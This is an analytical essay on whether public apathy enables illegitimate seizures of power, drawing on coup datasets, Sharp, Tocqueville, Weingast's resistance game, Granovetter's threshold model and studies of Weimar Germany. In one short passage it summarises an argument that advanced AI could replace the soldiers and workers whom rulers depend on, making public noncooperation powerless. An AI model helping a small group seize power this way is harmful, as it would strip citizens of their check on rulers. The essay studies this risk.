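# Public apathy as a precondition for AI-enabled seizures of power

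## Seizures of power, kinds of apathy, and how a public can stop a takeover

A seizure of power is the illegitimate takeover or entrenchment of a government by a small group. The group may be army officers, a president and a few ministers, or, in some recent scenarios, the heads of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). It is always tiny compared with the population it means to rule, and most of that population is usually paying attention to other things. Does their inattention matter when the group tries to take power?

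People disagree about how much public apathy matters to a seizure of power. Some think it matters a great deal, because rulers need obedience and an inattentive public obeys by default. Others see more danger in citizens who care too much and will forgive their own side almost anything. Still others think soldiers, judges and party leaders decide the outcome among themselves. AI might let future rulers manage without public cooperation, in which case an attentive public might be as helpless as an inattentive one. These views differ partly because people have different events in mind.

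### Coups, self-coups and erosion

The coup is the most familiar kind of power seizure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in fourteen earlier studies and defined a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. Their definition doesn't require deaths, and it excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup that deposed the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure. Of the 457 attempts they found, 227 succeeded, or about half. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, is broader and runs to early 2026. It lists 1,161 events, including 281 conspiracies. Of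 the other 880, 472 succeeded, or 54%.

Powell and Thyne also distinguish coups from uprisings. Student protests and riots in South Korea in 1960 eventually led President Rhee to resign, but their data exclude the event because nobody inside the state had tried to seize power. By this definition, ordinary citizens can obstruct or cheer on a coup but cannot carry one out. Some events are still hard to classify. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought for hours in Niger's capital against forces loyal to the military government. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) treats this as an apparent attempt to seize power, whereas ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) calls it a "mutiny", a term Powell and Thyne reserve for revolts that do not directly challenge the chief executive.

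In a self-coup, the leader who breaks the law is already in office. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, all of them sudden and illegal, with the sitting leader directly involved. A later one took place in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 and appealed it. On 4 December an appeal court set a separate sentence at 23 years for sending drones into Pyongyang to create a pretext for the decree (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*).

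Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and civil liberties, usually by elected leaders. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) traced a shift since the Cold War away from open coups and blatant election-day fraud and towards "executive aggrandizement", in which legitimately elected leaders remove the checks on their power. Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the usual European example. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how Orbán's governments reshaped courts and media over four election cycles, until voters removed him in 2026. The process is now common. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy, home to 41% of the world's population, though some were already autocracies.

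Scholars dispute where a self-coup ends and erosion begins. Goldsmith accepts that the two overlap, and Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, find many names for leaders' power grabs and little agreement on the concept. For a study of apathy, the useful difference is speed. The public has hours or days to respond to a coup and years to respond to erosion, but erosion may never reach a point where a response seems called for.

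### Five people who stay at home

Strictly speaking, apathy is a lack of interest in politics. Apathetic citizens do nothing during a takeover, but many citizens who are interested in politics also do nothing.

Five neighbours might stay indoors on the evening after a president suspends parliament, each for a different reason. The first is indifferent. She could easily find out what has happened but does not care to. The second is resigned. He follows the news closely and hates what he sees, but believes that nothing he does will change it. The third would gladly march but is afraid that the police will arrest her or that her employer will dismiss her. The fourth is ignorant of what has happened because he took the announcement for a routine recess. The fifth heard the speech, understood it, and is pleased, which political scientists would call tacit approval.

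Only the first of these people is apathetic, and research on democratic erosion gives reason to think the other four are common. Cebul (2025) notes in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, a review for Harvard's Ash Center, that erosion can be so gradual that voters do not recognise it until the final blows. He also stresses that illiberal leaders are often popular, and that their supporters may see a power grab as democracy at work. When society is polarised into hostile camps that put winning above shared rules, voters who dislike an abuse may let it pass because they fear the other party more. Repression makes activism dangerous and hard to organise. Cebul also considers resignation tempting enough that he warns American activists against "cynical defeatism".

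Turnout figures do not distinguish between these kinds of apathy. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of Hungary's 2026 election by the campaign group D-Hub, puts turnout at 79%, 9.4 points more than in 2022. Turnout was therefore already about 70% in 2022, when Orbán's party took 54% of the vote. Turnout was high both when democratic erosion continued and when it was defeated. The winning side in 2026 also drew in former non-voters, but the figures do not show how many had been indifferent until a candidate caught their interest and how many had cared all along but seen no point in voting.

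Protest counts have the same defect, since an absence of protest is compatible with all five neighbours. They may also include people who want the takeover. Cebul points to Thailand, where royalist activists repeatedly mobilised in favour of the military interventions that toppled elected governments. Telling these states of mind apart requires asking people what they know, what they want, and what they expect others to do. Surveys can do this reasonably well in an open society, but in a repressive one, frightened people have good reason to give the same answers as contented people.

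The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better news coverage helps someone who does not know what is happening but does little for someone who is afraid. A large, peaceful crowd might encourage both the frightened and the resigned. Neither news coverage nor a crowd is likely to sway someone who approves of the takeover.

### How a public stops a takeover

The theory behind public resistance owes most to Gene Sharp, who wrote on the strategy of nonviolent action from the 1970s. In Cebul's summary, every political system rests on relationships that depend on people's routine acceptance: workers turn up, officials process orders, soldiers obey. People can withdraw that acceptance. Noncooperation is the general name for refusing to do what a ruler needs done, and if enough people refuse, the ruler's "pillars of support", among them business, religious bodies and the security forces,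 start to give way. For that to happen, five things have to go right in order:

1. People notice that a takeover is under way.
2. They judge it illegitimate.
3. They expect enough others to act.
4. They act themselves.
5. Their action costs the ruler something.

A takeover is harder to notice when it proceeds through a new law on judicial appointments than when there are tanks outside parliament. Ignorance keeps people from noticing, and so does indifference, because people who do not follow politics find out late. The order of a leader's actions can also make a takeover harder to notice. In Turkey, according to event data that Cebul presents, attacks on the media and the opposition occurred throughout Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rule, but serious attempts to undermine key institutions began only about a decade in. By then, fewer outlets were free to warn the public.

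People must next judge whether the leader's actions are legitimate, and approval of the leader and polarisation distort that judgement. This is the contested step in a self-coup, because the leader can claim to be using the lawful powers of the office. South Korea's Constitutional Court did not rule until April 2025 that Yoon's decree had lacked legal grounds, but citizens and lawmakers had to decide on the night he issued it.

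The third step is a coordination problem, because each person will resist only if she expects enough others to do so. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults who all oppose the takeover, and each will join a protest only if she expects at least 300 others there. Everyone comes if they all expect a crowd, and nobody comes if they all expect an empty square, so either expectation proves correct even though the townspeople's opinions are the same. Now suppose 600 of them lose interest in politics. The remaining 400 can still fill the square if they expect one another to come. If 750 lose interest, the remaining 250 are too few to reach the threshold, however brave or well informed they are. Apathy in this model therefore does limited harm until about 700 people have lost interest, at which point it makes a protest impossible. The model is crude, since real thresholds vary from person to person and a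 few people will go out alone, but it shows why the share of engaged citizens may matter less than whether they know about each other.

Fear deters people most when they have to act. Action can mean marching, voting, striking, or, for a clerk, refusing to carry out an unlawful order. Voting is particularly useful against democratic erosion, because elections can still reverse it.

Whether any of this hurts the ruler depends on who takes part and what they withhold. Cebul stresses large and diverse participation, partly because it helps persuade insiders to defect, and defections from the security forces often bring down a violent ruler. Public action can also hurt a ruler by influencing other people's decisions. Lawmakers, not crowds, repealed Yoon's decree, but by Cebul's account the protests that month pushed parliament to impeach him. Timing also matters, because if a strike takes two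 weeks to bring down a junta, the coup still counts as a success under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

Because the steps follow one another, weaknesses multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that enough people notice, *p*₂ for the chance that they then judge the takeover illegitimate, and so on. The chance that the public stops it is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every term is 80%, *P* is about 33%, so a public that is fairly good at everything would still fail about two-thirds of the time.

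A lack of military support can also stop a takeover. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 that failed, according to Powell and Thyne, because he could not win support throughout the military. A failed coup therefore doesn't prove that citizens resisted, and a fair test of the theory has to separate their contribution from the army's.

### Preconditions and risk factors

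The claim that "apathy lets takeovers happen" could mean that apathy is a precondition for a takeover or that it is a risk factor. If apathy is a precondition, no takeover can succeed against an engaged public, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim. If it is a risk factor, it only makes success more likely, so we should expect counterexamples and need to compare how often takeovers succeed against apathetic and engaged publics. If, hypothetically, 60 of 100 attempts succeeded against apathetic publics and 40 of 100 succeeded against engaged ones, apathy would not be a precondition but could be a risk factor.

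They would not prove one, though. Hard times may both sour people on politics and tempt officers to attempt a coup, so apathy and coups could be correlated even if apathy doesn't cause coups. Takeovers can also cause apathy. Scheppele observes that the habits of democracy weaken the longer autocratic rule lasts, so apathy found after a takeover is weak evidence that the public was apathetic before it. Better studies would measure engagement in advance, and ideally would use a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography or timing made some places more engaged than others for reasons unrelated to the takeover. They would also include failed attempts. Several of the older coup datasets that Powell and Thyne examined recorded only successes, which could show that apathy isn't a precondition but not that it raises the risk of a takeover. Even a complete list of attempts leaves out the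 plotters whom an alert public deterred from trying.

The strong claim, that a takeover requires public apathy, already looks doubtful in theory. In the town of 1,000, a takeover can succeed with no apathetic residents because each expects the rest to stay at home. Broadening "apathy" to include resignation, fear, ignorance and approval could save the claim, but it would then mean little more than that takeovers succeed when nobody stops them. The weaker claim is more worth testing, namely that indifference in the strict sense makes takeovers more likely.

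An AI-enabled seizure of power is one that depends on advanced AI for labour, force, strategy or control of information. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. They argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace these people, so that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force. That would push *p*₅, and therefore the whole product, towards zero, however alert and determined the public was at the other four steps.

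## The case that a passive public lets power be taken

Rulers who cannot replace their soldiers, clerks and workers with machines need many people to go along with them. Several writers have argued that people will do so with little coercion as long as they are busy with other things. These writers disagree about whether a passive public lacks interest in politics, loyalty to civilian government, any place in politics to begin with, or confidence that others will act too.

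### Private comfort and the mild state

Alexis de Tocqueville gave the argument its best-known form in *Democracy in America* in 1840. His stay in the United States had persuaded him that a society of equals might be easy to tyrannise. After five more years of thought he was just as worried, but he now expected its rulers to be "guardians" rather than tyrants.

Tocqueville pictured a multitude of people, all equal and alike, each absorbed in small pleasures and in a circle of family and friends. Over them stands a state that guarantees their security, supplies their needs, manages their main concerns and is glad for them to be happy, provided they think of nothing else. It seldom forces anyone to act, but its many small, uniform rules constantly hold people back until they lose the habit of deciding things for themselves. He thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong words for this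 and never settled on a better one. Later readers call it mild or soft despotism.

In Tocqueville's view, elections do not cure this problem, because citizens "shake off their state of dependence just long enough to select their master". He thought freedom might be more necessary in small matters than in great ones. Grave oppression is rare and affects few people, while petty subjection affects everybody every day and wears down their will without provoking resistance. People who have given up running their own affairs will choose their rulers badly. He expected such a system to be short-lived, with the nation either building freer institutions or submitting to a single master.

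Isolation matters here as much as comfort. An aristocrat under attack had allies by birth, but an ordinary citizen in a society of equals has nobody bound to help him, so a government can easily get rid of him. Earlier in the same volume, Tocqueville concluded that when most people are engrossed in private business, even the smallest party can hope to get control of public affairs.

Voters choose Tocqueville's mild state, so it is not itself a seizure of power. He much preferred it to the worst outcome he could imagine, in which a government gathers all these powers and they then pass to a person or body answerable to no one. The citizens he describes are apathetic in the strict sense, which is unusual in this literature, but the state partly causes their apathy. He described and predicted such a society but gave no way to tell how much of the damage comes from apathy and how much the centralised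 state would do anyway.

### Soldiers, villagers and clerks

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer observed that armies are better organised than almost any civilian body and own most of the weapons, so it is surprising that they ever obey civilians. He found two weaknesses that hold them back: soldiers cannot administer a complicated society by themselves, and they lack a moral right to rule.

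The public determines how much the second weakness hampers them. Finer asked whether people broadly agree on how power should change hands and regard any other route as illegitimate, whether they agree on who holds supreme authority, and whether they belong to parties, unions, churches and other bodies strong enough to act on those beliefs. Where attachment to civilian institutions is strong by all three measures, generals have to lobby for what they want like any other branch of government. As that attachment weakens, they can blackmail ministers, then replace one civilian cabinet with another, and finally govern in their own name.

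In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the military strategist Edward Luttwak similarly lists conditions that a country must meet before a coup is feasible. The first is that social and economic circumstances confine political participation to a small fraction of the population. He had in mind poor countries where most people live in villages, cannot read and struggle to feed themselves. Politics there belongs to a small educated elite, and most people see a change of government in the capital as a dispute among strangers. Officials, too, are used to taking orders from whoever holds the office above them. Where many people take part in politics, citizens and officials have a stake in how a government gained its authority, and some will object if it took power in a coup.

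In Gene Sharp's theory, such objections matter because rulers depend on cooperation. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he traced a ruler's power to authority, the number of people who help the ruler, their skills and knowledge, habits and attitudes that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. Even punishment needs cooperation, since someone has to make the arrests and run the prisons.

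Sharp then asked why people cooperate, and gave seven reasons: habit, fear of punishment, a sense of moral duty, self-interest, identification with the ruler, lack of confidence in their own ability to resist, and indifference. He thought people have a zone of indifference, made up of commands they neither endorse nor mind and follow without thinking. A clerk who processes the payroll on the Monday after a coup may never have asked himself whether he supports it. In Sharp's view, the clerk still helps keep the new government running. The wider his zone of indifference, the more a ruler can ask of him before he stops to think, and Tocqueville's small, uniform rules would easily fall within it.

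### The group that stays out

If rulers depend on obedience and most people would be better off without their abuses, it is odd that the abuses so often succeed. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. A ruler can exploit those differences by harming only some citizens at a time. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns this model into a laboratory game.

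There is a ruler and there are two groups of citizens, A and B. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. He can instead take 6 from A. Half of that is lost in the taking, and of the 3 that remain he keeps 2 and gives 1 to B. The groups then decide at the same moment whether to challenge him or acquiesce. A challenge costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups make it, in which case the ruler ends up with nothing. Once he has moved against A, the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order, are:

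| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **A challenges** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

B does better by staying out whatever A does. If A challenges, B gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining in. If A acquiesces, B gets 9 by staying out and 8 by challenging alone. A can work this out, and since a lone challenge would only reduce its payoff from 2 to 1, A submits. The ruler foresees this, violates A's rights and collects 8 instead of 6. The combined payoff of all three falls from 22 to 19.

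Even without a bribe, B would have 8 by staying out and 7 by joining in. Any cost of resisting, however small, is enough to deter a group that doesn't care what happens to the other.

Weingast's way out is repetition. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and everyone knows that if either group ever lets a violation pass, the ruler will plunder both groups from then on. By standing aside today B gains 2 (9 instead of 7), but in every later round it gets 2 instead of 8, a loss of 6. Write δ for the weight B gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that 0 means that B ignores the future and 1 means that B values both rounds equally. B should help A if

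6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which works out as δ ≥ ¼. Even a fairly short-sighted group should therefore defend its neighbour, and a ruler who knows this will leave both alone. Weingast called such limits on government self-enforcing, because officials keep to them out of their own interest. His historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had moved against the Whigs while the Tories stood by, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after he had turned on the Tories as well. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, added that constitutions often form out of crises of this kind.

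The arrangement works only if B notices that the ruler has wronged A and realizes that it may be wronged next. A group that pays no attention to politics may do neither.

Repetition can also help the ruler, as Cason and Mui pointed out. He can punish B for helping A by attacking B in the next round and leaving A alone, and B then has to hope that A will help in return. In their experiments with 522 students at Purdue and Monash universities, the students playing the ruler soon learned to do this. In one set of eight-round games, there were nine cases in which the ruler attacked one player in the first round, only the other player resisted, and the ruler went on to dominate the game. In eight of those cases, he switched his attack to the player who had resisted.

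When players met new partners every round and could not communicate, the ruler violated somebody's rights 92.5% of the time, and both players resisted only 7.1% of the attacks that targeted one of them. Playing repeatedly with the same partners lowered the violation rate to between 67% and 88%, depending on the version of the game. Letting the two players also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist lowered it further, to between 44% and 60%. Joint resistance depended mostly on the player who was not under attack. It followed in 1% to 4% of cases when only the victim promised to resist, and in 48% to 70% when both players did. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rate of resistance when every player was a group deciding together.

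Students playing for a few dozen dollars have no police to fear, and the instructions never mentioned rulers or rights, so the percentages do not apply to real politics. The pattern is still good evidence for one part of the argument from passivity, that a victim's determination to resist achieves little when no one else joins in.

### One hundred people in a square

Weingast's groups decide simultaneously, but people in a real crowd can watch one another first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before he thinks the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds differ from person to person, whereas everyone in the imaginary town of 1,000 needed the same 300 companions. Granovetter's running example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and any other choice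 between two options that depends on how many others make it.

Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others had. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else joins.

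The average threshold in the square has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. If it rose because one person cared slightly less, that small change in one person has cut participation from 100 people to one. Indifference reduces participation most when it affects people who would otherwise have been among the first to act. Had the person with threshold 90 moved to 91 instead, the first 90 people would still have acted and only the last ten would have stayed out.

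Granovetter put the process in general terms. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have acted by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In a second example he spread the thresholds of 100 people along a bell curve with an average of 25. As long as the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Just above that figure nearly everyone does. The average person is equally willing in both crowds, but the first has too few people at the eager end to get things going.

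Granovetter suggested that a newspaper would report the first crowd in the square as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme case, an imaginary group in which everyone is keen enough to join if just one other person does. But nobody has a threshold of 0, so they all wait. An observer could easily mistake the empty square for apathy.

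Macy and Evtushenko also tested how fragile these cascades are. People in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, which real people do not. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness, so that people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, most of the fragility disappeared. With Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point and exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the randomness added, practically all of them reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and kept the cascade going. Crowds of 1,000 got there within ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

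This weakens the claim that one slightly less interested person can end a national movement. It weakens the argument about apathy less, and may even support it. In the simulations with randomness, a crowd's behaviour followed the general strength of its members' interest more closely than it did with exact thresholds. A broad decline in interest matters in a large population, even though one person's loss of interest hardly does.

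### Inaction without apathy

Luttwak's condition is weak evidence that apathy lets coups succeed, because it concerns who takes part in politics, not how everyone else feels about it. A villager who cannot read, lives three days from the capital and belongs to no organisation might care passionately about who governs but have no way to take part. If coups were more common in countries with many such villagers, the cause could be poverty, isolation or the habits of the civil service rather than apathy.

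Finer's argument has a similar gap, since attachment to civilian institutions is different from interest in politics. Someone can find politics tedious, skip most elections and still regard a military government as unthinkable. The Thai royalists who mobilised in favour of coups, by contrast, were intensely engaged in politics but weakly attached to elected government. Of the steps by which a public stops a takeover, attachment mostly affects whether people judge the takeover illegitimate, while apathy mostly affects whether they notice it and bother to act. Some political scientists have even defended apathy as a steadying influence, which would make no sense if apathy were the same as disloyalty to the constitution.

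In the two formal models, as in the town of 1,000, people stay passive without being apathetic. B stays home in Weingast's game because resisting would do it more harm than good, though B may be following events closely. Macy and Evtushenko's eager group stays home because there is no one to start. Fear would have the same effect, since expecting more harm from acting raises a person's threshold just as losing interest does.

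The best reply is to concede that takeovers can succeed without apathy, and to ask what indifference does to a coordination problem that already exists. A small addition to Weingast's game gives an answer. Suppose B cares about A to some degree, and would value the defeat of the attack at *s* on top of its own payoff. Suppose also that B puts the chance that A will challenge at *q*. B gets 9 by staying out. By challenging, it can expect

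*q*(7 + *s*) + (1 − *q*) × 8,

which exceeds 9 when *q* is greater than 1/(*s* − 1). If *s* is 5, B will join in as soon as it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that A will fight. If *s* is 3, it needs to be more than 50% sure. If *s* is 2 or less, no degree of confidence is enough. Less concern for others therefore means that people need more certainty about each other before they move, and certainty is exactly what they lack in the first hours of a takeover.

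Cason and Mui derived a similar result: players who dislike seeing the ruler profit resist on a victim's behalf only if they think the victim is likely enough to resist too. Their experiments suggest that some people are like this. Students who met only once joined forces against an attack on one of them 7.1% of the time, which purely selfish players would never have done.

The same reply is a partial defence of Luttwak's argument. Citizens who have chosen to withdraw from politics are, like his villagers, unlikely to object on the first day of a takeover. But people who can read, own telephones and belong to unions can return to politics quickly if something alarms them, which the villagers could not. Voluntary apathy should therefore help a takeover less reliably than exclusion did, and it cannot be a precondition in Luttwak's sense.

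A general decline in interest probably also matters more in a slow takeover than in a fast one. Macy and Evtushenko's crowds overcame their gaps because there was time for somebody to act before enough others had. Democratic erosion gives a public many such chances, so the overall level of interest should matter a good deal. The outcome of a coup should depend more on the few people willing to go first and on whether groups the plotters have not yet moved against care about those they have. A national survey of political interest could easily miss both.

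## The case that mobilised citizens and elites are the greater danger

The argument from passivity rests on the assumption that politically engaged citizens will protect elected government. Some political scientists think engaged citizens are the greater danger, since the people who helped bring down democracies often cared a great deal about politics. Others think ordinary citizens matter little either way, because politicians, generals and judges decide whether a democracy survives. These two objections are hard to reconcile, because if the public hardly affects the outcome, its passions can't be the main threat.

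### In defence of apathy

In 1954 the British political scientist W. H. Morris-Jones published "In Defence of Apathy", an article excerpted on the classical literature blog Laudator Temporis Acti (2021). Nazi Germany, which had expected its citizens to march, salute and vote on command, had fallen nine years earlier. Morris-Jones thought that many of the ideas behind a supposed duty to vote belonged in "the totalitarian camp". He wrote that apathy shows tolerance of human variety, improves the tone of political life, and acts as a "counter-force to the fanatics", whom he considered the real danger to liberal democracy.

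The idea is much older than that regime. Aristotle preferred a democracy of farmers to one of townspeople, partly because farmers live scattered across the country and seldom feel the need to assemble. Bernard Berelson and his colleagues made a modern version of the argument in *Voting* (1954), a study of the 1948 presidential election in Elmira, New York. They reasoned that compromise would be very hard if every citizen cared intensely about every issue, and that people who care less can change sides, accept defeat and make disputes less intense.

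In *Political Man* (1960), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset concluded that a surge in participation can be a symptom of a democracy breaking down. His example was Germany, where turnout rose from about 76% in 1928 to 82% in 1930 and almost 89% in March 1933, while the Nazi share of the vote went from under 3% to 18% and then 44%. Lipset suggested that a stable democracy may depend on a widespread belief that the next election will not change very much.

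The Depression could have driven both turnout and the Nazi vote, so the figures don't prove that higher turnout caused the Nazi gains. They also suggest a weakness in Morris-Jones's argument, because many Germans who had ignored the 1928 election voted in the elections that followed, some of them for Hitler. Their indifference held the fanatics back only while times were good, and it had not made these voters loyal to the parties that supported the constitution.

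### When participation outruns institutions

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, explained why the same level of participation might be harmless in one country and disastrous in another. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) he set out three ratios:

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility = political participation
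- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation occurs when people move to cities, learn to read and begin to want more than their parents had. If the economy cannot satisfy them, they become frustrated, and if they see no way to rise by their own efforts, they turn to politics. The result depends on institutionalisation, by which Huntington meant how durable and widely valued a country's parties, parliament and courts have become. Strong parties can turn new participants into members and voters. Where parties are weak, each group acts directly with whatever means it has, so the rich pay bribes, workers strike, students riot and soldiers stage coups. Huntington expressed these relationships as ratios without units, so nobody can calculate with them, but they still predict that more participation without stronger institutions brings more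 instability.

In his 1968 handbook on coups, Luttwak argued that a coup was feasible only where a small fraction of the population took part in politics. Huntington, writing in the same year, expected coups where many people did. The two views can be reconciled, because both the villagers in Luttwak's poor countries and the crowds in Huntington's lack organisations that connect them to the state. Finer had already looked for such organisations, namely parties, unions and churches strong enough to act on their members' beliefs. If all three were right, political interest protects a government only when citizens have organisations through which to act on it.

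Huntington extended the argument to rich democracies in *The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975), a report to the Trilateral Commission, a private group of prominent North Americans, Western Europeans and Japanese. His chapter on the United States described a surge of participation in the 1960s that left the government doing more but with less authority. Americans took part in campaigns more than their rising education levels would have predicted, and strikes by public employees rose from 28 in 1961 to 412 in 1970. Huntington thought a working democracy usually needs "some measure of apathy and noninvolvement". He conceded that excluding groups such as Black Americans had been undemocratic, but believed it had also helped the system to function. As those groups joined in, he wanted all groups to show more self-restraint.

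Self-restraint differs from apathy. A citizen can ask little of her government, follow its conduct closely and still protest if it cancels an election. Huntington also feared a government too weak to impose sacrifices, which is nearly the opposite of a seizure of power. He listed the press's role in forcing Richard Nixon from office over Watergate as one sign that authority had declined, but that episode can also be seen as a successful defence against an abuse of power.

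Members of the commission made much the same complaint when they discussed the draft in Kyoto. One suggested studying the excesses of "the governors" instead, and several wanted more democracy. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, then director of the London School of Economics, thought people naturally wanted to participate once they became full citizens. He believed the public had become too fragmented to hold anyone to account, and that cutting education or making the media more dependent on governments would make that worse.

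Carole Pateman had already answered the earlier defenders of apathy in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). Drawing on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Stuart Mill and the socialist writer G. D. H. Cole, she argued that people learn to govern themselves by doing it. Taking part in decisions teaches them how things work, makes them weigh other people's interests and gives them confidence that they can change something. Surveys showed that poorer and less educated people were the least interested in politics and often the least tolerant. Pateman argued that this was because most of them spent their working lives taking orders. Theorists who cited their apathy as a reason to keep participation low were mistaking a result of exclusion for human nature.

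Pateman's remedy for apathy was to give people a say at work. She cited surveys in which employees who had some influence over their jobs also felt more able to influence their government, and she examined the workers' councils of Yugoslavia. The surveys don't show which came first, since confident people may be more likely to get jobs that offer more say. Her argument also implies that a country whose citizens have years of practice running their own organisations should be hard to take over, but Germany had many such citizens in the 1920s and the Nazis still took power in 1933.

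### Choirs, gymnasts and the Nazi Party

Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, argued that Germans were enthusiastic joiners of clubs and associations, and that this helped to destroy their democracy. These groups had flourished in the nineteenth century and multiplied after the First World War. Middle-class Germans who had given up on the national parties put their energy into them, often alongside people of their own class and religion, and the Nazis found many skilled organisers there. Berman was challenging a theory, descended from Tocqueville's fear of isolated citizens, that many writers had used for decades to explain the rise of the Nazis. They held that modern life had torn people away from village, church and family, and that these lonely people joined the first movement that offered them somewhere to belong.

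In *Uncivil Civil Society*, Berman (2021) recalled that she had been challenging a consensus, which the political scientist Robert Putnam had helped to form, that a vigorous civil society strengthens democratic government. *Civil Society and Democracy: Weimar Reconsidered* (2009) argues that she misread how Germans organised and exaggerated the importance of the state. The dispute was hard to settle because Berman had no figures comparing German towns.

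For *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth wrote to or telephoned archives across Germany in search of city directories from the 1920s, which listed local clubs along with doctors and bank branches. Directories survived for 229 towns and cities and contained 22,127 associations, excluding political and religious groups. Sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and societies of animal breeders made up more than 45% of the total, and military associations another 13.5%. The researchers then matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi membership cards, which included 9,169 people who had joined in those towns between 1925 and January 1933.

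In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi party over the period, compared with 28 in other towns. Large cities, Catholic areas and working-class areas had fewer clubs and different politics, so the main analysis adjusted for all three. After this adjustment, people still joined the party at least 15% faster in towns where club density was one standard deviation higher. Clubs for chess, hiking and rabbit breeding predicted Nazi recruitment as well as veterans' associations did.

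Personal contact probably explains much of this. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members. Consistent with his example, Satyanath and colleagues found that existing party members attracted recruits faster where there were more clubs, especially before 1929, when most Germans had never met a Nazi.

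Some towns may have had a nationalist spirit that led to both more clubs and more Nazis. To test this, the researchers used data from the 1860s. German states had restricted associations until the revolution of 1848, and the restrictions ended in different ways in different places. Clubs that formed early tended to last, so the researchers predicted each town's club density sixty years later from the number of gymnasts it had in 1863 and the number of singers it sent to a festival in Nuremberg in 1861. Predicted density was associated with Nazi recruitment, and the estimates were two to four times larger than the original ones. This method works only if the singers and gymnasts of the 1860s affected Nazi membership solely through later clubs, which nobody can prove. When the researchers compared only towns within the same German state, the main estimate fell by about half, and the one based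 on the 1860s data was no longer statistically significant.

The effect on elections was modest. One standard deviation more clubs was associated with an extra 0.9 percentage points of the vote for the Nazis in 1928, when they averaged 3.4% in these towns, and an extra 1.4 points in March 1933, when they averaged 40%. Clubs helped the Nazis when they were a fringe party, but do not explain why the party gained mass support almost everywhere.

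The link also depended on how stable a state's government was. Satyanath and colleagues measured stability by how long each state's longest-lasting government and party had held office, and how much of the time at least one of the main pro-democratic parties had governed. Outside Prussia, the largest state, club density strongly predicted Nazi entry in the less stable states and had no connection with it in the more stable ones. In Prussia the link was weak, though not reliably different from the average elsewhere. This is roughly the pattern Huntington would have expected. But Prussia's government also banned uniforms and demonstrations, pursued the Nazi stormtroopers and for long periods prohibited Hitler from speaking, so firm policing may explain part of the apparent benefit of stability.

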